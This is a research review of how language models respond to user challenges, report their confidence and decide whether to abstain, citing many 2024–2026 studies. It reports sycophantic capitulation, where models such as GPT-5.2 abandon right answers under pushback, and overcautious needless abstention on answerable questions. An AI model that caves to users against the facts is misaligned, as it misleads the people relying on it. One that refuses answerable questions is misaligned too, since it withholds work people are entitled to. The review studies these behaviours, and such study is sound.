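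Asking "Are you sure?" can therefore lead one model mostly to correct errors and another mostly to abandon right answers. Of the changes between right and wrong answers that followed the question, seven of Gemini 3 Pro's nine were corrections, compared with six of GPT-5.2's 78. A user who saw GPT-5.2 change its answer had some reason to prefer the original.

Whether accuracy rises also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Under "You are wrong!", Gemini 3 Pro was much readier to change wrong answers than right ones, but it had so many right answers to lose that its total still fell by three. Llama 4 Scout was readier to change its right answers, yet its total rose by four because most of its answers had been wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions at first, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers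 and loses a share *k* of its right ones, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The challenge raises accuracy when *a* is below c / (c + k). For Gemini 3 Pro under "You are wrong!", that threshold is about 81%. The model started at 84.5%, so the challenge lowered its accuracy.

Lee also found that the effect of a challenge can depend on how long the model's reply is allowed to be. He asked small open models multiple-choice questions, objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and capped the reply at either 96 or 1,024 tokens. With the short cap, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and lost 8.4% of its right ones. With the long cap, it corrected 43.2% and lost 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.6 points with the short cap and rose by 3.8 with the long one. A challenge can apparently prompt a model to rework a problem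 if the token limit leaves enough room.

This is the best evidence that a bare challenge can help, but it comes from small models, and the questions listed the right answer among four options. Even with full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Smaller and older models do worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that two 2024 models with one to two billion parameters lost over 40% of their right trivia answers under pushback and corrected only about 13% of the wrong ones.

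Fewer studies have measured calibration itself before and after a challenge, and their results conflict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, 2026) sent persuasive messages to three models from 2024, and calibration error rose in most comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the calibration error of a confidence measure based on output probabilities rose from 6.4 to 26.4 points. In 23.7% of the conversations where the model became more confident, its answer had changed from right to wrong.

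*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that when a user insisted on a wrong answer, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, also from 2024, fell from 59% to 44%. The calibration error of its stated confidence also fell, from 50 to 38 points, which resembles the improvement that users report. But its stated confidence was about 30 points too low both before and after, so the smaller error did not make the figures trustworthy.

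One of Tran's measures, the AUROC of the stated confidence, improved from 0.56 to 0.73. Stated confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better, although fewer answers were right. Zhang, Li and colleagues used the same model and trivia collection with different prompts, and found that the calibration error of stated confidence rose from 44 to 58 points. Because the effect reverses with different prompts, it only weakly supports a general claim that challenged models are better calibrated.

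### Objections that supply another answer

Real objections often include an alternative, as in "I think it's Rome", so the model may be responding to the disagreement or to the alternative. Tran separated the two by giving Qwen2.5-7B different follow-ups to the same 200 trivia answers, of which 119 were right.

| Follow-up | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 12 (10%) | 4 (5%) |
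| Objection with no alternative | 71 (60%) | 12 (15%) |
| A wrong answer, stated plainly | 77 (65%) | 1 (1%) |
| The right answer, stated plainly | 10 (8%) | 57 (70%) |

Qwen adopted the user's answer at similar rates whether that answer was right or wrong. When the user objected without suggesting an alternative, Qwen mostly changed right answers to wrong ones, presumably because it had to find its own replacement and most of the possibilities were wrong. Several other models adopted users' answers in much the same way, although Phi-4 was far better at resisting wrong ones.

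Gupta and colleagues found a related effect in SycEval, a benchmark that scripts objections of increasing strength. Objections that named a rival answer increased the share of final answers matching the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 points, compared with objections that didn't. The smallest increases were in Qwen3-4B, the only model of the three from 2025. A further problem, according to *FIGS* (2026), is that SycEval's overall sycophancy rate includes wrong answers that a model corrects after a valid challenge. A model's sycophancy score could therefore rise when its answers become more accurate.

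Models can change a correct answer when a user argues for a wrong one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options, then presented these to models that had just answered correctly. The researchers avoided social pressure in their wording, stating only that "this reasoning supports another choice as correct". Qwen3.5-35B changed 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 changed 23.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, changed 97.3%. Longer arguments were not consistently more persuasive.

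Every model gave way more often when the prompt said the model had written the argument in an earlier session. GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4%, and Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 64.3% to 83.0%. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, a model's tendency to favor its own output made it more likely to keep its first answer, but a similar tendency seems to have made it less likely to do so here.

These changes are harder to classify as capitulation, because the model did receive a reason. But the study challenged only right answers, so it can't show whether the same models would have yielded more readily to sound arguments against wrong ones. The format may also matter. According to Nikeghbal and colleagues, *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models often deferred to a user's counterargument in conversation even when they could identify the correct response if shown both together. A user who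 wants a fair comparison may do better to present two answers together without saying whose they are.

### Pressure that continues for several turns

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respond to repeated challenges to their answers. The models judged whether texts were safe, toxic or written by AI, among other tasks. The challenges were repeated over ten turns and ranged from mild doubt to a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the hardest condition, another language model adapted its arguments to the conversation.

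Repeating or trivially rewording the request changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted pushback changed 25% to 71%, and the adaptive persuader changed 62% to 91%. Repeating one mild objection had little further effect after the second turn, but the adaptive persuader kept producing new changes throughout.

Where the correct label was known, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, as did 70% with the adaptive persuader, so the pressure made the judges less accurate. Right verdicts may still have been more stable than wrong ones. If 60% of the changes were from right to wrong, but more than 60% of the first verdicts were right, then a wrong verdict was more likely to change than a right one.

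The study deliberately used borderline texts, which inflates some of the rates. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts that changed under scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the adaptive persuader was just as effective. The best predictor of a change was disagreement among the nine models' first verdicts. A changed verdict may therefore be a sign that the case is contested, which is useful to know even when the new verdict is worse.

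University of Arizona News' *Study* describes similar problems in seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. All of them were more susceptible to repeated misinformation on obscure topics, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. Four models corrected every error when given a second opportunity, but this figure means little without the rate at which they abandoned right answers, because a model that changes every answer on request would also abandon all its wrong ones. *Jagged Judges* shows that long conversations still destabilise newer models' answers.

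### Softer wording without a change of mind

A model can also become more apologetic after a challenge but keep its answer, which can mislead a user who reads only the start of the reply. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its full-length replies with phrases such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied this difference between manner and judgment in moral advice. They had GPT-5.6 Terra write more receptive versions of replies telling people on an online forum that they had behaved badly. Receptive language acknowledges the other person's view, stresses points of agreement and hedges claims. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten replies scored much higher on common measures of "social sycophancy".

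Such language has benefits. In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated receptive versions of human-written replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and they expected the person seeking advice to be more likely to listen. The improvement for model-written replies was only 0.13 points. Moral advice differs from factual questions, which have an answer key, but in both cases a reply can be polite without conceding the facts, as in "I can see why you'd think that, but the answer is still Rome."

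Hedges that a model adds after a complaint are therefore poor evidence of uncertainty. They may reflect real uncertainty about the answer or only be a polite way to disagree. To tell which, the user needs to know whether the model would hedge a correct answer just as much after a complaint.

### Asking without disagreeing

A neutral follow-up asks about the answer without suggesting that it is wrong. The simplest is to ask the question again, but this is a weak check within the same conversation. When its earlier answer was visible, Gemma 3 12B never changed it without opposing advice, and the prompt "Again, briefly." led Qwen2.5-7B to correct only 5% of its errors. A model may repeat an answer only because the earlier one is still in its context.

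Opening a new chat removes that influence. Tran found that a fresh chat corrected none of 81 persistent errors, but the test always used the model's most likely wording, which made the same answer very likely to return. Ordinary chatbots usually vary their wording, so a second chat with one may be more informative.

Asking for a confidence figure works better. Saadat and Nemzer also asked their models, in separate conversations, how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 100. They added the figure to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. GPT-5.2 got 133 answers right and 67 wrong, so if it had given every answer the same figure, it could have scored at most (133 − 67) × 100 = 6,600. It scored 8,543, so on average it must have been more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

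The same reasoning applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 7,876 when reporting the same figure every time could have earned it at most 6,200. Both models therefore gave useful information about their first answers when asked a neutral question, even though "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon more than half of its right answers and "You are wrong!" did the same to Claude. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 13,795 was the highest, but it is less impressive than it looks because reporting 100 every time would have earned it 13,800.

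Letting a model abstain can also separate right answers from wrong ones. Tran told Qwen2.5-7B that it could reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident. The model abstained on 94% of the 81 questions it had twice answered wrongly and on 62% of the 114 it had twice answered correctly. This meets the criterion, but the model also withheld most of its right answers.

None of these experiments asked models to list the weak points of an answer. Such a request is appealing because it doesn't name a rival answer or say that the first one is wrong, and it lets the model check its reasoning, which helped in Lee's tests. It could also reveal an unsupported detail, such as an invented date, that a yes-or-no challenge would leave in place.

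However, asking a model for weak points implies that there are some, so the model might list objections even to a sound answer. When *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* asked models to address a reviewer's likely concerns, they added more unfounded qualifications than under any other instruction. A fair test would ask for weak points in both right and wrong answers, then check whether the models find more serious faults in the wrong ones.

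## Whether models can sense their own uncertainty and act on it

When Saadat and Nemzer asked for a confidence figure, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher figures for their right answers than for their wrong ones, so something in these models must have differed between the two cases. An instruction such as "say so if you don't know" relies on that difference. It can fail if the model has no signal of its uncertainty, meaning no internal quantity that differs between the questions it will get right and the ones it will get wrong. It can also fail if the model has a signal but reports it badly, or if the signal has too little influence on whether the model answers or abstains.

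### Having a signal and reporting it

Signs of a model's uncertainty are fairly easy to find in its token probabilities. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) averaged the log-probabilities that models gave to the tokens in their answers. This average separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a model with only a billion parameters.

Models' verbal reports of confidence are less dependable than their internal confidence. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small vision-language models on pictures obscured by fog. Their internal confidence still helped predict whether they were right. But on a task that required identifying something in the picture, verbal confidence hardly changed in three of the four models that reported it. In the largest, Qwen3-VL-4B, it fell to 0.61 while internal confidence stayed at 0.84,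 so neither measure is always more sensitive.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, whether a model simply makes up a plausible figure when someone asks for its confidence. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's own answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break after the answer can't depend on a request that comes later. If the model worked out its confidence only on request, altering those activations should not affect the rating.

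Pushing the activations towards the pattern typical of high-confidence answers raised Gemma's confidence rating, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Copying the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered the rating, although the question and answer had not changed. The rating therefore draws on an assessment that forms while the model processes the answer, before anyone asks for a rating. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only part of this assessment.

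The ratings therefore have some basis, but they separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well (AUROC 0.71). Prompts can improve how models report their uncertainty. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), telling models in the system prompt that they are good at judging their own knowledge brought their wording closer to their internal uncertainty.

### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

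Kumaran also led the most thorough test of whether the signal influences a model's decision to answer, a four-phase study reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, and two newer models from 2025, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the choice, so the results describe models that readily abstain when invited to.

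The first phase used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which the researchers had converted to multiple choice with four options. The models had to reply with a single digit and could not abstain. The researchers took the probability of the chosen digit as the model's internal confidence. Measuring confidence in this phase matters because an option to abstain would have taken up some of the probability.

The raw probabilities were much too high. To correct them, the researchers used another 1,000 questions to find a constant for each model, then divided the model's raw scores by it before converting them into probabilities. The constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, which would change a 98% to 2% split between two options to about 72% to 28%. The correction reduced the four models' calibration errors from 24–39 points to 3–11 points.

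On the 1,000 test questions, the AUROC of this corrected confidence ranged from 0.63 for Gemma to 0.75 for GPT-4o. The researchers also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The AUROC of these ratings was only 0.53 to 0.60.

### What the models did when they could abstain

In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt strongly encouraged caution. It said it was "better to be safe than sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

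To see what drove the choice, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to other quantities:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Confidence is the figure from the first phase. "Difficulty" is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, so a higher value means an easier question. Fitting finds the β values that best match the model's decisions.

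When the sum in brackets is zero, σ gives exactly one half, so the model is as likely to abstain as to answer. The confidence at which this happens is the implicit threshold. It is implicit because nobody told the model to use it, and the researchers inferred it from behaviour. For Gemma, the fitted sum was:

2.692 − 5.575 × confidence − 0.837 × difficulty

At the average difficulty of 0.66, the formula predicts that Gemma would abstain half the time when its confidence is about 38%. The predicted rate falls gradually, from about 74% at 20% confidence to about 23% at 60%.

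The next table shows the proportional drop in the numbers of right and wrong answers from the first phase to the second.

| Model | Accuracy, no abstaining | Abstained | Fall in right answers | Fall in wrong answers | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 53% | 63% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 80% | 87% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 39% | 53% | 67.5% |
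| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 25% | 31% | 38% |

(The published figures for Gemma don't quite agree with each other, and another reading of them puts its abstentions at 31%.)

Abstention was only slightly selective, with all four models withholding a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. GPT-4o gave about 229 fewer wrong answers and about 337 fewer right ones. It skipped more than half the test, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

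Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than any other factor the researchers tested. Its effect was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, how easily a search could find relevant Wikipedia text, or any single feature of the question's wording. But confidence left most of the variation unexplained. With confidence as the only predictor, the statistical fit was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

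The thresholds also warrant some caution, because the 77% for GPT-4o comes from a version of the formula that includes predictors besides confidence. The published coefficients for the version with confidence alone imply a threshold of about 56%.

Verbal confidence was barely better than chance at identifying right answers, yet it helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for internal confidence. Abstention apparently depends on some kind of self-assessment that has little to do with whether the answer is right. The researchers also looked for hidden knowledge in Gemma by training a simple detector to recognise correct answers from its activations. The detector's output did not help to predict when Gemma would abstain once they controlled for both kinds of confidence.

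### Changing the signal directly

A correlation between confidence and abstention could have some other cause, so in the third phase the researchers altered Gemma's activations. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with a wide gap between its probability for the answer and its probability for abstaining, and 25 with a narrow gap. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a direction. Then, while Gemma answered 500 other questions, they added or subtracted a multiple of this direction, at most 6% of the size of the activations.

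Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest push towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%, and the strongest push towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

This shows that activity along the direction controls whether Gemma abstains. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the answer, because the researchers had chosen the questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining. A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. The 67% is almost a restatement of the result, since moving probability away from abstaining makes Gemma abstain less.

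The push also changed how often Gemma answered much more than it changed the accuracy of those answers. With the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right.

### Telling the models which threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the researchers added a threshold to the prompt and varied it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The prompt instructed the models to estimate privately, on a scale from 0 to 100, the probability that their answer was correct. They were to give the answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose option 5 to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The models still had to reply with a single digit, so they could not work out the estimate in writing.

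Every model abstained more often at higher thresholds, and confidence from the first phase still helped to predict which questions a model would skip. An ideal model would compare its confidence directly with the threshold, so one extra point of confidence would offset one extra point of threshold. For DeepSeek, it offset 1.05 points, which is close to ideal. GPT-4o (1.80) and Qwen (1.49) gave their confidence too much weight, and Gemma (0.66) gave it too little.

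GPT-4o was also strongly inclined to abstain. A model that followed the instruction exactly and was 80% confident in its answer would answer at any threshold below 80%, but at that confidence GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was 46%. It also switched from answering to abstaining gradually. The fitted formula implies that, at the same 80% confidence, GPT-4o would abstain about a fifth of the time at a threshold of 3% and still answer about a fifth of the time at 89%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 points for every ten-point increase in the threshold. A stated threshold made GPT-4o more cautious, but GPT-4o did not treat it as an exact cutoff.

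Kumaran and colleagues conclude that instructing a model when to abstain changes its decision rule and leaves its underlying confidence essentially unchanged. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this. The confidence figures came from the first phase, before any instruction, so the instruction could not have changed them. When the researchers measured confidence under the instruction, it already reflected the abstention threshold. A developer who gives a model such an instruction therefore can't treat the probabilities it then produces as a clean measure of its underlying confidence.

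### How much the wording mattered

The threshold prompt that worked for the other three models failed with Gemma. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about 34% above that. The threshold had no statistically significant effect.

The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, keeping the meaning and answer format. At a threshold of 100%, no answer can qualify, so a model that followed the instruction would always abstain. Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time with 13 of the 20 paraphrases. For the main experiment, the researchers used a paraphrase that produced 100% abstention. It changed "if you are more than T % confident" to "should your confidence be above" the threshold.

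Gemma's fourth-phase results therefore show what it can do with a prompt chosen because it worked. A developer who tried only the original prompt would have wrongly concluded that Gemma could not use its confidence at all. With different wording in the second phase, its confidence did predict when it abstained. An instruction's failure to work is thus poor evidence that a model lacks a signal of its own uncertainty. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* makes a similar point about image models, for which the wording of an invitation to abstain "becomes a calibration parameter".

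A prompt's wording can also make a model abstain when the questions don't justify it. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of these answerable questions, but in the medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues it abstained on only 38.2% of questions whose correct option the researchers had removed. The tests differed in subject and format, but the cautious tone of the prompt used with the answerable questions probably explains much of the gap.

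A third kind of test checks whether models act on their own confidence without being told to be cautious. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models from 2024 and 2025 play a game in which they could answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate. The prompt included examples of how well the teammate had done on similar questions, and the team's goal was to answer as many questions correctly as possible. A model that could use its own confidence would keep the questions it was likely to get right.

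Many models drew on their own confidence to some extent when deciding whether to keep a question or pass it to a teammate. After removing the influence of obvious cues such as topic and question length, Ackerman measured how closely keeping a question tracked having answered it correctly before. On a scale where 1 is perfect, no model exceeded 0.3. The match reached nearly 0.5 when the decisions were compared with how concentrated the model's probabilities were, which is a more direct measure of confidence. Newer models generally did better. However, some models hesitated to pass questions to a teammate that had never been wrong, so habits from post-training may prevent a usable signal from affecting the decision.

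### A default that familiar names switch off

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that make the decision. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They built a simplified copy of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others. They then tested their explanations by altering the same features in the real model.

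Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise. It replied that it could find no definite record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. These were activated by other features that respond to almost any message in the chat format, so declining seems to be the default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

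Artificially activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them during the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

This circuit suggests how a hallucination can arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the features for known people and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers think the model recognised Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed its default refusal even though it could not recall a particular paper. When they weakened these features enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of the research team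 whose name was less familiar to it.

If this account is right, whether the model answers depends on how familiar the subject is, which is only a rough guide to whether it can recall the particular fact. Questions about obscure details of well-known people would then be the most likely to produce wrong answers.

The evidence comes from a handful of examples, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to change the features by unusually large amounts to alter the replies, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

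### Doubt that arrives too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the decision on a larger scale, in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including recent ones such as Qwen 3.5. Half of their questions were unanswerable, either because nobody knows the answer or because the supplied text did not contain it.

For each question, they looked at the model's scores for the first token of its reply. They compared the best-scoring token that could begin an abstention ("Insufficient", for example) with the best-scoring token of any other kind:

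margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions the margin was positive, meaning the models were set to answer. This share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers argue that in these cases information about unanswerability was often present but did not determine the decision. The models were also set to abstain on 32% of the answerable questions.

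To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each attention head (a part that moves information between words) and each processing block in the model. They trained the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first with pressure to turn every dial up and then with pressure to turn every dial down. A dial follows the pressure unless its part affects the decision. Typically about 5% of the parts had dials that resisted, and the researchers call these parts the commit-abstain circuit.

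The parts that favour answering tended to lie in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. Even when a model correctly abstained, the margin rose towards answering for roughly the first 80% of its layers and then dropped sharply. When it wrongly answered, the drop came later and was too small to make it abstain. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination on such questions as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

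Moderately strengthening the late parts cut wrong attempts at unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Training a small separate network to read the circuit's activity and make the decision worked better. It decided correctly in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% when the researchers went by the sign of the margin, and needless abstentions fell to 12.7%. Part of this gain may have come from a better cut-off, because the researchers tuned one for the new network and left the margin's at zero. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, also rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so the models carried more usable information than their replies reflected.

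The two circuit studies seem to disagree about whether models start out inclined to decline or to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default unless recognition overrode that, whereas in the ten open models a tendency to answer built up first and doubt had to override it. The difference may come from the models' training or from the questions, since an unfamiliar name is easier to detect than a missing document. Neither study tested the other's models, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, which include many of the most troublesome hallucinations.

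### Errors made with full confidence

Training can make a model's confidence much more informative, but it may not reveal these errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They tested the models on whole topics excluded from the training data. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, a trained readout of their activations correlated with their accuracy at 0.73.

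The researchers then asked what the models had learned to detect. One possibility is accuracy itself. Another is consistency, meaning how strongly a model's probability is concentrated on one option, whether or not that option is right. They defined it as:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 1%, but its consistency is about 0.88. A readout that tracks consistency will show high confidence in this wrong answer.

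When Qwen3.5-9B predicted its performance on medical topics absent from its training, its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. It never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), although it did worse than that on many questions.

On arithmetic, confidence instead tracked accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training ones, and across all the datasets, confidence tracked accuracy better the closer a question was to the training data. Models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency when tested on medicine or general science. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from examples how well it does on particular topics, but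 can't apply this knowledge to unfamiliar ones. It can still track consistency there, because it can detect consistency on any question.

A model has no direct access to the truth, and training text contains falsehoods. The researchers suggest that if a model learned a false statement as firmly as a true one, both may produce the same internal signal, so errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside". The experiment can't prove this because it used small, compressed models that answered without reasoning. Larger models, or models that work through a question first, might catch some of these errors.

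If the pattern holds more widely, it limits what any instruction to admit uncertainty can achieve. Such an instruction can help when a model spreads its probability over several answers, as it should for the birthday of someone it has never encountered. It can do little when the model gives nearly all its probability to one wrong answer. An error made with 97% confidence passes a 90% threshold, and raising the threshold to 98% would remove it along with every correct answer given with 97% confidence.

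Catching these errors takes information from outside the model, such as a source document, a search result or a person who knows the subject. The arithmetic results suggest that a developer with an answer key for a single field could also train a model on its own record of right and wrong answers in that field. For questions very different from those in the record, a high confidence figure mainly shows that the model would give the same answer again.

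## Telling a model when to answer and when to abstain

An instruction such as "say so if you don't know" can only change how confident a model must be before it answers, because it gives the model no new facts. For example, if a model's best guess at a date has a 60% chance of being right, the instruction may lead the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but the guess would still have a 60% chance of being right.

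This makes it easy to misjudge an instruction. A model that abstained on a random 40% of questions would make 40% fewer errors but also lose 40% of its right answers. The test, as with a challenge from the user, is whether the model withholds a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. To measure both shares, researchers need to know what the model would have answered when it abstained, so they either run the same questions without the option to abstain or ask for a best guess after each "I don't know".

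### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. L is the error penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means p must be greater than (1 − p) × L. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only when p is above:

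t = L / (1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call t the correctness threshold. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the rule works out as follows:

| Error penalty | Threshold | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | abstain |

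The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong marking. The second matches AA-Omniscience's net score.

A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. If t is 0.75 and the model has a 60% chance of being right, answering earns 0.6 on average and abstaining earns 0.75. Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to understand because the reward is the threshold.

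The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so someone who knows how people will use the model has to choose the penalty.

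The rule also assumes that the model's estimate of p is accurate. Suppose a model assigns each answer in a set an 80% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. Under a penalty of 3, it will answer because 80% is above the 75% threshold, and it will lose an average of 0.6 points per question even though it follows the instruction.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Traditional penalties apply only when someone marks the answers, so they don't appear in the model's prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", a question that also states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. Their sample wording for a penalty of 1 gives the points for right and wrong answers, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the sample wording is that only fully correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its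 best guess.

A February 2026 experiment tested this approach on four leading models at their default settings, using all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The models received each question first without a rubric, then with rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. These rubrics described the scoring as a reward for abstaining, but a smaller test that described it as a penalty gave similar results.

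| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Score with a penalty of 1, no rubric | Score with a penalty of 1, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The first two columns of scores come from marking the same answers in two ways. The gap between them equals the share of wrong answers, which was 44% for GPT-5 and 28% for Gemini 3 Pro.

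Every model scored higher when told about the penalty. With a penalty of 1, a model gains a point by withholding a wrong answer and loses a point by withholding a right one. If GPT-5's remaining answers stayed the same, its gain of 0.13 means that it withheld 13 more wrong answers than right ones for every 100 questions. It started with fewer wrong answers than right ones, so it must have withheld a larger share of the wrong ones. The same reasoning applies to Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5's gain is harder to interpret because the model already abstained on about a third of the questions without a rubric and may have started answering some of them.

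The models almost always abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero even when the prompt included the rubric, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have estimated them reasonably well but answered below the threshold anyway. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

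The experiment mainly tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt the consistency check described earlier, which makes a model abstain when two of its answers disagree. The check lowered accuracy without a rubric (from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro), but with a rubric it raised every model's score at every penalty.

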